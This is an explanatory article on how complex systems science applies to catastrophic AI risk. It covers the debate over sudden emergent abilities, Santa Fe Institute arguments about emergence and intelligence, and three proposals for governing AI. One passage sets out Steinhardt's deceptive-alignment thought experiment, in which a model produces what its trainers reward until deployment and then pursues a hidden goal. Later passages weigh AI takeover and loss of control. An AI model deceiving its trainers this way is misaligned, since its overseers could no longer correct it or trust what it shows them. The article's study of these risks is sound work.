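# Complex systems science and catastrophic AI risk

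## Complex systems science and the AI risks it is applied to

Complex systems science is the study of how large numbers of interacting parts produce behaviour that no part shows alone. Its subjects include ant colonies, cities, financial markets, power grids and the climate. In recent years, some of its practitioners have begun to study the inner workings of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word), groups of AI agents that exchange messages, and the economies and infrastructure in which companies deploy these models and agents. Some of this work concerns catastrophic risks, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Complexity scientists disagree about how serious those risks are, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much they can learn from the field.

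### What makes a system complex

The usual definition of a complex system comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and AI pioneer. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) roughly defined it as a system with a large number of parts that interact "in a nonsimple way", where the properties of the whole are hard to infer from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. The difficulty is practical. Simon did not think that wholes contain some extra ingredient, and a scientist could believe that everything reduces in principle to its parts and still have to study the whole to make progress. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, counts Simon's paper among the field's must-reads. However, the definition sets no minimum number of parts or degree of difficulty, so it covers almost any widely used software, and calling AI a complex system establishes little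 about its dangers.

A traffic jam shows what Simon meant, because it can form without an accident, roadworks or a busy slip road to cause it. In the 1990s physicists began to model cars as particles, each of which adjusts its speed to the car in front, and their models produced jams with no such cause once the road held enough cars per kilometre. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) tested this with real drivers in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*. They put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 kilometres an hour and follow the car ahead safely. Traffic flowed evenly at first, but small differences in spacing grew, and after three minutes five cars had bunched into a jam that forced drivers inside it to stop completely. The jam travelled backwards round the circle at roughly 20 kilometres an hour, the same speed as jams on real motorways.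 No driver intended the jam, and nobody could have found it by inspecting each car separately.

### Tools and institutes

The traffic physicists used tools that the whole field shares. Statistical physics derives the collective behaviour of many similar units, such as the atoms in a magnet, from how they interact. Dynamical systems theory uses equations to describe how a system's state changes over time and where it settles. In agent-based simulation, a researcher gives each simulated individual a few rules of behaviour, runs the program and observes how the group behaves. Network models represent a system as points and links, so a researcher can delete a point and see what else fails.

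Three institutes recur in the work on AI. The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico grew out of weekly discussions that George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, convened in 1982. According to German's *Conception to birth*, the founders incorporated it in May 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute. They planned to bring the tools of physics, computation and biology to the social sciences. The institute's *SFI In Depth* says it now has about 30 resident researchers and 110 external faculty, and describes its work as theoretical.

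The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna leans towards applied research. It began in 2016 with three scientists and now has 80, according to the Complexity Science Hub (2026), and its projects range from studying supply chains to tracing criminal cryptocurrency payments. Its president, the physicist Stefan Thurner, is also an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute and co-leads the project Mapping the Evolution of AI, according to *Stefan Thurner* (NOMIS Foundation).

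The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon founded the Cascade Institute at Royal Roads University in British Columbia in 2020 to study how crises in different global systems worsen one another. The institute's *Institute Origins* lists climate change, pandemics, financial instability and nuclear war among the risks that concern it. The document mentions "pernicious social impacts of digitization" but does not name AI. The institute has since published an assessment of what AI and data centres mean for Canadian financial institutions. It is also a partner of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies risks of human extinction, and Homer-Dixon sits on that centre's advisory board, as CSER's *Thomas Homer-Dixon* notes.

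### The ideas behind the AI cases

Emergence is the appearance of system-level properties that can be described without tracking every part. The jam on the circular track is an example. Cars constantly leave its front and join its back, but its size and speed hold steady, so an observer can predict where it will be in half a minute without knowing which cars will be in it. Coarse-graining means replacing many small-scale variables with a few summary ones that still predict what happens. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of the theory of fluid flow, which uses bulk quantities instead of tracking individual molecules. Writers on AI often use "emergence" more loosely, for any ability that appears suddenly and unexpectedly.

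Feedback occurs when the result of a change acts back on its cause. Positive feedback enlarges the effect of a change, while negative feedback dampens it and helps to keep a system stable (LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*). "Positive" does not mean desirable here. A bank run is positive feedback, since each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to withdraw. A thermostat works by negative feedback. AI already takes part in positive feedback loops. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Their predictions influence what people pay, and those prices then shape the next predictions.

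When reinforcing loops overpower stabilising ones, a small change in conditions can tip a system abruptly into a different state, which is called a critical transition or tipping point. The Cascade Institute's *Scientific Foundations* stresses that scientists may know such a shift is becoming more likely and still have little idea when it will come, and that it is usually very hard to undo. A collapsed fishery, for example, may not recover even if the conditions that ruined it go away entirely. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Other abrupt changes are temporary, such as traffic jams. The difference matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because a loss of control that people could reverse within a week would be a bad accident rather than a catastrophe.

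Interdependence means that parts of one network need parts of another to function. Kolt and colleagues describe how a power cut can take down the internet, which then causes further power cuts and disrupts telecommunications. Such a chain of failures is called a cascade, and network scientists have a mathematical model of how it can bring down two linked networks together. The danger therefore depends largely on how connected the systems are, and Kolt and colleagues infer that AI systems in closed settings probably pose less severe risks. However, AI systems are becoming more connected. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* points to AI's entry into biological research, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decision-making, and argues that this changes how dangers in those areas spread and interact.

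Losses from wars and market crashes follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most losses are modest but a few are enormous and can account for a large share of the total. Human heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. When a distribution is heavy-tailed, a long calm record is poor evidence about the worst that can happen. Kolt and colleagues argue that feedback and interconnection make complex systems especially prone to rare, extreme events, and that AI could add to them. In their example, a faulty AI system at a wastewater plant discharges untreated effluent, harming people and marine life, with wider consequences if critical infrastructure depends on the same system. That would be serious, but far less severe than the end of civilisation. Heavy tails are a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but they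 do not establish how extreme those outcomes could be.

### One model or the interacting whole

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Harms such as biased hiring software and widespread fake news do not count unless they combine into something far larger. Some researchers take that possibility seriously and call it accumulative risk, the risk of a catastrophe caused by many smaller, interacting harms rather than a single decisive event.

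The alignment community is made up of the people who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, along with their organisations and online forums. It is named after alignment, the task of making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. The community usually studies one model and its goals. It asks whether training has given the model an aim that nobody wanted, whether the model would behave well under test and differently afterwards, and whether its developers could still correct it or switch it off. These questions arose from concern that a single very capable system could take control.

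Complexity scientists start with the whole interacting system, which for AI includes many models, the people who rely on them, the firms racing to sell them and the infrastructure underneath. Such a system might produce a catastrophe even if no model has a bad goal, much as a traffic jam can form without a bad driver. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) draws on complex systems research to describe "structural risk", meaning dangers that arise at the level of society as AI spreads quickly through it, in addition to technical failures and malicious use. Kolt and colleagues describe a mechanism in which economic incentives and corporate governance may lead firms to put AI into high-stakes settings without sufficient safeguards. The danger then comes from those incentives and governance as much as from any defective product.

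The two units of study overlap. Some alignment researchers work on groups of agents and on society-wide loss of control. A single language model, with its billions of adjustable numbers, is also a complex system by Simon's definition. Simon remarked that where a scientist stops dividing a system into parts is somewhat arbitrary. For example, some biologists treat the cell as an elementary part, while others study it as a system.

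Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers is probably the best defence of studying one model at a time. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever a phone call interrupts him. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts and then joins them, so he loses little work when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon concluded that complex things which evolve will tend to consist of fairly stable subsystems, and that careful scientists can usually treat a subsystem as a simple unit. If AI models are separable in this way, the alignment community loses little by studying them individually. One reason to doubt that they are, which Kolt and colleagues point out, is that many products now run on the same few foundation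 models (large general-purpose models that firms adapt to their own uses), so safety failures in different places may be correlated. Researchers have to measure how tightly AI systems depend on one another case by case.

### Words, concepts and methods

Simon opened his paper by warning that metaphors borrowed from another field can help or mislead, depending on whether the similarities they capture are significant or superficial. Work on AI can borrow words, concepts or methods from complexity science, but only the methods yield predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

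"Emergence" is the clearest example of a borrowed word. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, citing the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" for the idea. Krakauer and colleagues report that most of the roughly 100 papers in a later review follow this usage. Anderson's meaning, new summary variables with laws of their own, has almost disappeared. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, instead credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a phase transition (an abrupt change of state, as when water freezes) rigorous, and notes that their paper has more than 5,500 citations. Krakauer and colleagues have the stronger case, because the 2022 definition picks out abilities that nobody could have foreseen by extrapolating from smaller models, and so gives no way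 to predict when the next one will appear.

The concept borrowed in the argument about shared foundation models is useful to regulators because it gives them a reason to look for common dependencies and to expect failures to occur together. But it doesn't establish how much dependence is too much, and Kolt and colleagues think it is probably impossible to forecast the precise course of some of the feedback loops they describe. LaForge and colleagues, several of whom are complexity scientists, call complexity "a useful heuristic" for governing AI and leave open whether it can also help identify specific tools.

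Physicists used the mathematics of interacting particles to predict that free-flowing traffic should break down above a critical density, then tested the prediction with cars on a circular track. In the 2008 experiment, Sugiyama and colleagues chose a number of cars that their model placed above that density, and they reported jams with 22 and with 23 cars. Smooth flow would have counted against the theory. The result shows that a jam needs no bottleneck, but it does not locate the critical density, so the experiment tested only part of the theory. *Characterizing and distinguishing free and jammed traffic flows* (Tadaki, 2016) reports that later circuit experiments confirmed the transition and yielded an estimate of that density. Researchers who apply the same physics to a language model, or to a crowd of AI agents, also need to name the quantity that corresponds to density, predict the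 value at which behaviour should change, and run the test. They would need separate evidence that the change would be catastrophic.

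## The Santa Fe Institute on emergence in language models

Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability that arrived without warning would leave little time to prepare. In 2025 David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, together with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, argued that sudden jumps are the wrong evidence for emergence. They concluded that language models show emergent capability at best, and that nobody has yet shown them to be intelligent. However, a system can do great damage without being intelligent in their sense.

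### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then do much better. The usual example is three-digit addition, for which Krakauer and colleagues quote accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Experts could also misjudge why a model failed. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with three times as many parameters, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

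In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits. If only perfect answers count, its accuracy on an answer of L digits is p^L. The sum of two three-digit numbers can have four digits. On four-digit sums, models that got each digit right 32%, 53% and 95% of the time would score about 1%, 8% and 81%. Those scores closely match the famous jump, but the underlying skill improves fairly steadily, given that the largest model is 13 times the size of the middle one.

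They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by counting errors instead of perfect answers, the jumps became smooth improvement. When they asked more questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules that give either full marks or none. They also produced a jump in image reconstruction by setting a pass mark for networks whose errors fell smoothly with size.

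Changing the metric does not remove every jump in performance. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that some reported cases were mirages. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training and scored them on multiple-choice exams by the probability they assigned to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only once a model's error at predicting text had fallen below a threshold. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, finds that some discontinuities remain under smoother scoring, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures.

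### Steinhardt's lesson for safety

Wei and colleagues adapted their definition from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who had already connected emergence with danger. In Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he warned that training on human ratings would increase the incentive for models to deceive, and that improving capabilities would make deception more feasible. His series *More Is Different for AI* (2022), which takes its title from Anderson's essay, argues that future systems will differ in kind from present ones, and that some of their failures may appear so quickly that it would be unsafe to wait for them before acting.

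One part of the series, *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, works through a thought experiment about deceptive alignment. Suppose a model plans far ahead to maximise some quantity other than the one its trainers reward. If it pursues that quantity openly, training will alter it, so its best plan is to produce exactly what the trainers reward until they deploy it, and then pursue the other quantity. Steinhardt at first found this implausible, mainly because the models of the time were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own situation. Emergence removed that doubt, since both skills are useful for many tasks and could appear without anyone designing them. He still had doubts because the story doesn't explain why training would produce a model that maximises a hidden quantity, and because detailed stories about the future are nearly always wrong. He ended up expecting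 something similar, with many of the details different.

Steinhardt compares the problem to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that Enrico Fermi built in Chicago. The pile would have done nothing with 56 layers, but with 57 and no supervision it would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby. Fermi was safe because he could predict the threshold from theory, measure the pile's approach to it, and stop the reaction with cadmium rods. Steinhardt thinks AI developers have no equivalent of these safeguards, though he believes they can get them.

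Schaeffer drew the opposite lesson from his own work. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports his view that people can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. However, some dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all work, an attacker who succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, this rises to 36%, and at 99% to 82%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which makes the rise less steep, but smooth progress in a skill can still produce a sudden change in what the skill can achieve. The metric argument offers some protection, but only if evaluators measure success on each step and not just on the whole attack, so that they can see the change coming.

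### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues set aside the dispute about jumps and focus on whether a system has reorganised in a way that makes coarse-graining possible. Their example of fluid flow shows how much coarse-graining can shorten a description. Tracking every molecule in a cup of water would require three numbers for position and three for momentum for each of roughly 8 × 10^24 molecules, or about 5 × 10^25 numbers in all. On a grid of a million points, with one number for pressure and three for velocity at each, fluid dynamics needs only four million numbers to predict how the water will slosh.

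This is emergence, and more than a convenient approximation, because once a physicist knows the pressure and velocity across the cup, learning the position of any one molecule does not noticeably improve the forecast. An engineer can therefore use the fluid equations without knowing any molecular physics.

Such a description can work without any abrupt change. The fluid equations, for example, become more accurate as the number of molecules in a container grows. An abrupt change can also occur without a new description. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that fails until a programmer writes the last loop and then works perfectly, although nothing has emerged. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard in their survey and conclude that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense.

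Scaling a language model differs from boiling or freezing water in other ways. Heating water changes one quantity, its temperature, whereas scaling a model changes billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of interdependent text, or both, even though the graph shows a single axis marked "scale". Water also has phases with clear boundaries, while it is unclear whether a model's abilities have phases at all.

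Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that at least some of them should hold before anyone uses the word "emergence". Scaling means that adding components produces a new organisation with a simpler description. Criticality means a rapid change, as at a phase transition, that also brings a new description, so abruptness can count as evidence, but not by itself. Compression means that the system forms and uses condensed representations. Novel bases are a small internal "alphabet" from which the system can build a large range of patterns. Generalisation means that what a system learned for one task works on tasks of a different kind.

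The list is less precise than the fluid example suggests. The paper does not specify how short a description must be or how accurately it must predict, so two researchers could examine the same network and disagree about whether anything had emerged. They would at least know from the paper to look inside the model.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two routes to emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complicated behaviour. For example, quartz generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do it. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the parts have absorbed structure from a complicated environment. Brains, economies and language models are examples. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters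 individually, using an enormous amount of human writing.

Emergence is harder to establish in a language model than in a crystal. Surprising behaviour in a crystal must come from the interaction of its atoms, but a language model's surprising answer may already have been in its training text. Neural networks can approximate almost any function, and arithmetic is a function, so training on enough worked sums might in effect program a model to add. The more knowledge about the world language contains, the weaker the case for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues therefore hold that a language model's outward behaviour alone can never establish emergence.

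The Santa Fe Institute researchers do not rule out emergence in systems that learn. They accept that flocks of birds and networks of neurons show emergence, although evolution or learning shaped the parts, and they call human intelligence "truly emergent". A trained language model could therefore show emergence too, but establishing this requires evidence of a compressed mechanism inside the model as well as a high score.

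Such evidence exists but is thin. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found what looked like a representation of the board inside it, although nobody had told the network that there was a board. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a possible case of emergence through compression. But another study concluded that the network had a large "bag of heuristics" instead of one neat model, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that it uses its board representation to choose moves. They find ongoing work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. It shows that a network of the type used for images reorganises its learned features just as its error peaks and begins to fall again. They also cite a model trained on text that can predict how certain physical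 systems will develop over time, as some evidence that language models can generalise.

Berti and colleagues turn the standard into three questions that an experimenter can answer: whether a simple circuit in the network tracks the ability, whether altering that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit's state makes knowledge of the individual weights unnecessary. Researchers have begun to answer these questions for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

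### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a proven emergent capability would not amount to emergent intelligence, which they define as the use of compact internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort. In their example, a physicist who understands that gravity weakens with distance by an inverse-square law can apply the same idea to electric charge and sound with small changes. A calculator contains many efficient procedures and beats any human at arithmetic, but it cannot detect similarities between them or adapt one into something new. They describe a gifted mathematician, who is often a rather poor calculator, as doing "more with less", and language models as doing "more with more".

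Krakauer and colleagues support this partly with findings from Anthropic researchers who traced the workings of a model. Even simple responses seemed to depend on so many entangled causes that no short account of them was accurate. Krakauer and colleagues also cite the models' heavy use of energy and an experiment on learning. Monkeys and humans can learn by trial and error which arbitrary symbols go together in which context, and populations of neurons in the hippocampus come to represent the context. A human who is told the rule in a sentence can form the same representation in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model.

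This last contrast is less clear than it looks. Language models can do new tasks from a written instruction or a few examples, without any change to their parameters, and Wei and colleagues based much of their catalogue on this ability. From the outside, this resembles a person following a spoken rule. Nobody has established whether the instruction produces a comparable reorganisation inside the model, so the experiment does not settle the question.

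### Existential risk and uneven abilities

The 2025 paper challenges a premise behind many fears of human extinction or loss of control, though it discusses neither outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has written that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". Krakauer and colleagues reply that he is confusing a collection of capabilities with intelligence.

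Mitchell has been more direct elsewhere. Her list of publications includes a 2019 *New York Times* essay, "We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'", which ran three years before ChatGPT. In a 2025 review of Christopher Summerfield's book *These Strange New Minds*, Mitchell contrasted people who see language models as intelligent agents with people who see them as "cultural technologies", such as libraries. She noted that it would be strange to claim that the Library of Congress "knows" more than any living person. If models resemble libraries, a takeover makes little sense, because a library has no goals. The comparison gets weaker once a company connects a model to tools and lets it act for hours, since a library can't send emails or run code. At a Santa Fe Institute meeting on risk in September 2026, Mitchell spoke about how to define and evaluate intelligence and agency.

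Her recent writing focuses more on unreliability. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) explains that AI tools excel at some problems and surprisingly fail at others that look similar. Among humans, skill at one task often predicts skill at related tasks, but with these tools it may not. She cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks there is no easy fix because the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The journal chose the phrase "dangerous unknowns" in the essay's subtitle. In *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, Mitchell says she had proposed the calmer "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

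Some strange failures of AI systems have simple engineering causes. Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public discussion at Princeton, included an example in which ChatGPT was asked to draw a room without an elephant. It drew one with an elephant and told the user that there was none. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and had no access to the picture. A developer can fix a fault like that by connecting the two. Failures to generalise would be much harder to fix, and an operator might not discover them until the system encountered a case that its tests had not covered.

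### Whether catastrophe requires intelligence

Uneven ability usually causes ordinary harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or a broken program. It could contribute to far worse harm if an operator put a system in charge of critical infrastructure or weapons because of its strengths, and the system then failed at something it does poorly. The size of the disaster would depend on what the system controlled and whether people could step in.

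In deliberate misuse and loss of control, by contrast, the danger comes from what the system does well. A system needs none of what Krakauer and colleagues call intelligence to find flaws in software, design a pathogen or persuade people to hand over money. These are capabilities, and Krakauer and colleagues expect machines to exceed humans in many capabilities, as calculators did long ago. They also point out that every elegant method has a brute-force alternative that does the same job. An attack does no less harm because the system behind it used a great deal of electricity and understood very little. A system's lack of intelligence in the Santa Fe sense is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

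The sceptic's best reply is that takeover would require improvisation, which a collection of narrow capabilities should be worst at. A system that seized and held power would face people actively trying to stop it, in situations it had not been trained for, and its blind spots would give them openings. This is a reasonable argument that takeover is harder than a model's test scores suggest, but it depends on models continuing to generalise badly. Jaggedness also makes the danger harder to estimate, since a model that fails at something easy may be excellent at something dangerous. Evaluators therefore have to test each dangerous skill directly.

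Two results from 2026 bear on how badly models generalise. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The other result comes from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the same model scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

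The mathematics result fits the 2025 paper fairly well, because Krakauer and colleagues expected machines to surpass people at many particular tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit less well. A player has to work out unfamiliar rules on the spot, which is close to what they mean by generalisation, one of their five conditions. They wrote that there was "little reason to expect" intelligence from systems that developers train to do well on benchmarks. That doubt looks less justified than it did in 2025, although the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much performance depends on the software around the model.

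They can reply that scores do not reveal compressed internal concepts. One system might solve a puzzle with a simple idea and another with a huge store of special cases and a long search, and both would get the same score. Mitchell has kept working on this distinction and co-authored the 2026 paper *Distinguishing performance from competence in evaluations of humanlike abstract reasoning*. The reply is correct about emergence, and it supports the claim that intelligence remains unproven. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the models lack intelligence, which also needs evidence about their internal workings. Nor does it reduce concern about risk, because a high score on a dangerous task is a warning whichever system produced it.

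For safety, the most worrying possibility is that Krakauer and colleagues are right and no short description of these models exists. They value emergence partly because summary variables help people control a system. Fermi, for example, could control a nuclear chain reaction by tracking whether each generation of neutrons was larger than the last, without following individual atoms. If a language model has no short description, its developers may never find an equivalent variable, and they would have to learn what it can do by testing one ability at a time.

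## Three proposals to govern AI as a complex adaptive system

If developers can find out what a model does only by testing one ability at a time, governments have to write rules for systems that nobody fully understands. Three groups of researchers argue that complexity science can help. They treat AI as part of a complex adaptive system, a complex system whose parts change their behaviour in response to one another. Those parts include models, firms, users and regulators, so a new rule can prompt firms to behave in ways that defeat its purpose.

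Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, argue that regulators should be ready to act early and on incomplete evidence. Noam Kolt and Michal Shur-Ofry are legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Reuven Cohen is a mathematician at Bar-Ilan University. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues (2024), in *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI*, mainly call for new international institutions and wider access to AI research. Their paper came from a study group that New America, a Washington think tank, convened with Princeton and Arizona State universities. It has 18 authors, including the ecologist Simon Levin, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Cristopher Moore of the Santa Fe Institute. Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024), in *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*,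 focus on slower harms. They want governments to simulate how AI affects inequality over many years, and to let the people affected help assess the risks. Dániel Kondor and his coauthor Fariba Karimi, both at the Complexity Science Hub, worked with outside researchers on the paper.

### The case for acting early

Kolt and colleagues start from how quickly and unevenly AI changes. The computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. Like Steinhardt, they think new abilities can appear without warning. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. Developers also train new models on text generated by older ones, which can pass on and compound errors. With these factors and the possibility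 of cascades, regulators may not understand a danger until it is too late to do much about it.

The remedy comes from an earlier paper, *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19* (Malcai and Shur-Ofry, 2021). Courts usually ask whether a restriction on people's freedom is proportionate to the harm it prevents, and they expect the government to have good evidence. Malcai and Shur-Ofry argue that this test goes wrong when harm grows exponentially. Britain had 13 confirmed cases on 24 February 2020, 677 two weeks later and 12,647 two weeks after that. Suppose that closing the border would have kept out ten infected travellers. They would have added about 77% to known cases on the first date, but less than 0.1% on the last. The evidence for a serious epidemic was far better in late March, but by then a border closure could achieve almost nothing.

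Malcai and Shur-Ofry therefore propose an "inverse proportionality test", under which a court may approve a harsh measure early and reject the same measure later. New Zealand's border closure and lockdown, which began before anyone in the country had died of Covid-19, would pass. Israel's second border closure, in September 2020, might fail, because the country already had tens of thousands of active cases. They also compare Greece, which locked down fully within two weeks, with Spain, which took four weeks and had far more cases after a month. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much, but the test's reasoning about exponential growth doesn't depend on it.

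Early data can also mislead. Researchers followed more than 3,000 people who trained at a gym in Oslo in May 2020 and found no infections. Someone later presented the result to the Israeli parliament as evidence that gyms were safe, but Oslo had almost no new cases at the time, so the study could show little about whether they were. A small trial in which an AI agent causes no harm may likewise show little about its safety if the danger only arises once thousands of agents interact.

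For AI, Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators act on good-enough evidence. For example, testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses might report interim results that suggest a dangerous ability. Regulators could then tighten safety standards at once instead of waiting for the final results or a study that establishes the exact probability of harm. Delay can multiply the harm as a failure spreads from one system to the next, whereas the burden of extra safeguards tends to grow steadily.

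This argument about costs is sound, but it leaves out the probability, p, that the threat is real. Early action that costs C and would prevent harm H is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C. Multiplying harms make H larger. When H is 100 times C, a regulator should act on any threat with more than a 1% chance of being real, a much lower threshold than courts usually set. But someone still has to show that p is above 1%. A regulator who responds to hundreds of alarms below that threshold will impose costs greater than the harm prevented.

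During the pandemic, governments could estimate p and H because people were already ill and epidemiologists could measure how fast cases doubled. Kolt and colleagues identify nothing in AI that corresponds to the infection. Training compute grows exponentially, but it is an input, and harm need not grow at the same rate. The pandemic argument would apply directly to a malicious program that copied itself between AI agents, because its doubling time could be measured, but for most other risks the argument is an analogy.

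Another difference is that a company running a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user in an afternoon, whereas no government could withdraw a virus. Late intervention can therefore still work for such a model, unless the damage is already done or essential services have come to depend on it. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so the case for acting beforehand is much stronger.

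Scholars of technology policy recognized without complexity science that regulators tend to act late. They call the problem the Collingridge dilemma, after a 1980 book: early on, governments know too little to regulate a technology well, and later society depends on it too much to change course. Environmental lawyers had also developed the precautionary principle, which supports action before anyone has conclusively shown harm. Critics complain that it ignores the benefits a society gives up. Malcai and Shur-Ofry add a rough rule for when to use the principle, which is when a danger multiplies, spreads quickly and threatens the whole system. Kolt and colleagues add another criterion, the degree of connection between AI and other systems. These criteria are useful for sorting cases, although the actual thresholds are left to future work.

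LaForge and colleagues also cite the Collingridge dilemma, but they are more worried about haste. They warn that policymakers might panic over a new AI function and regulate it in a way that locks in some of its more dangerous features. Such a mistake is difficult to undo because of the system's dependence on its past, which also makes late intervention difficult.

### Rules that can change

Kolt and colleagues also ask for institutions that revise their rules as they learn, an idea they take from environmental management. They found some of this in each of the four existing frameworks they examined. The US standards institute NIST calls its AI risk framework a "living document". The EU AI Act lets officials amend certain provisions without rewriting the whole Act. However, none of the frameworks specifies what information should lead to a change.

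Kolt and colleagues don't regard that as a fault, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency and officials need discretion. But they also ask for thresholds that trigger timely action, and a regulator with full discretion can always decide to wait. Ease of change also doesn't guarantee that changes will be based on evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the easiest of the four to alter, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

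Kolt and colleagues' recommendation on scale has a similar difficulty. If millions of people use a faulty trading tool, human inspectors can't check every use, so they think automated oversight may become necessary. But they also list AI systems that evaluate other AI systems as a possible source of dangerous feedback loops. They acknowledge that automated oversight has risks but offer no model for determining when it makes the whole system safer.

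### The EU's definition of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that one institution's failure will spread to others and bring down the system. The EU AI Act uses the same term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. Kolt and colleagues object that the Act treats systemic risk as little more than large-scale harm. They quote its reference to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society, and argue that it overlooks unpredictable failures that cascade through connected systems. Their February 2025 preprint made this point in a single sentence. The final version, published in August, adds that the Act does not use "systems thinking" at all.

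Kolt and colleagues' criticism is partly right. Their quotation omits the end of the definition, which also requires that the risk can spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model and use it. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The legislators had therefore thought about cascades. But the definition leaves out feedback. It describes harm spreading from a model to its users, and not, for example, a power cut that disables an AI system the grid operator needs to restore power. The word "foreseeable" is less of a problem than they suggest, because a regulator can foresee that cascades will happen without foreseeing the path of any particular one.

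A deeper mismatch is in how the EU AI Act decides which models pose systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than a set amount of computation (10^25 operations, according to Kondor and colleagues). The European Commission can also designate a model after an alert from its scientific panel, which is close to the early trigger that Kolt and colleagues want. But these criteria are largely about the model, whereas complexity science would focus on its connections. For example, a modest model that controls a city's water supply could matter more than a powerful one with no access to anything.

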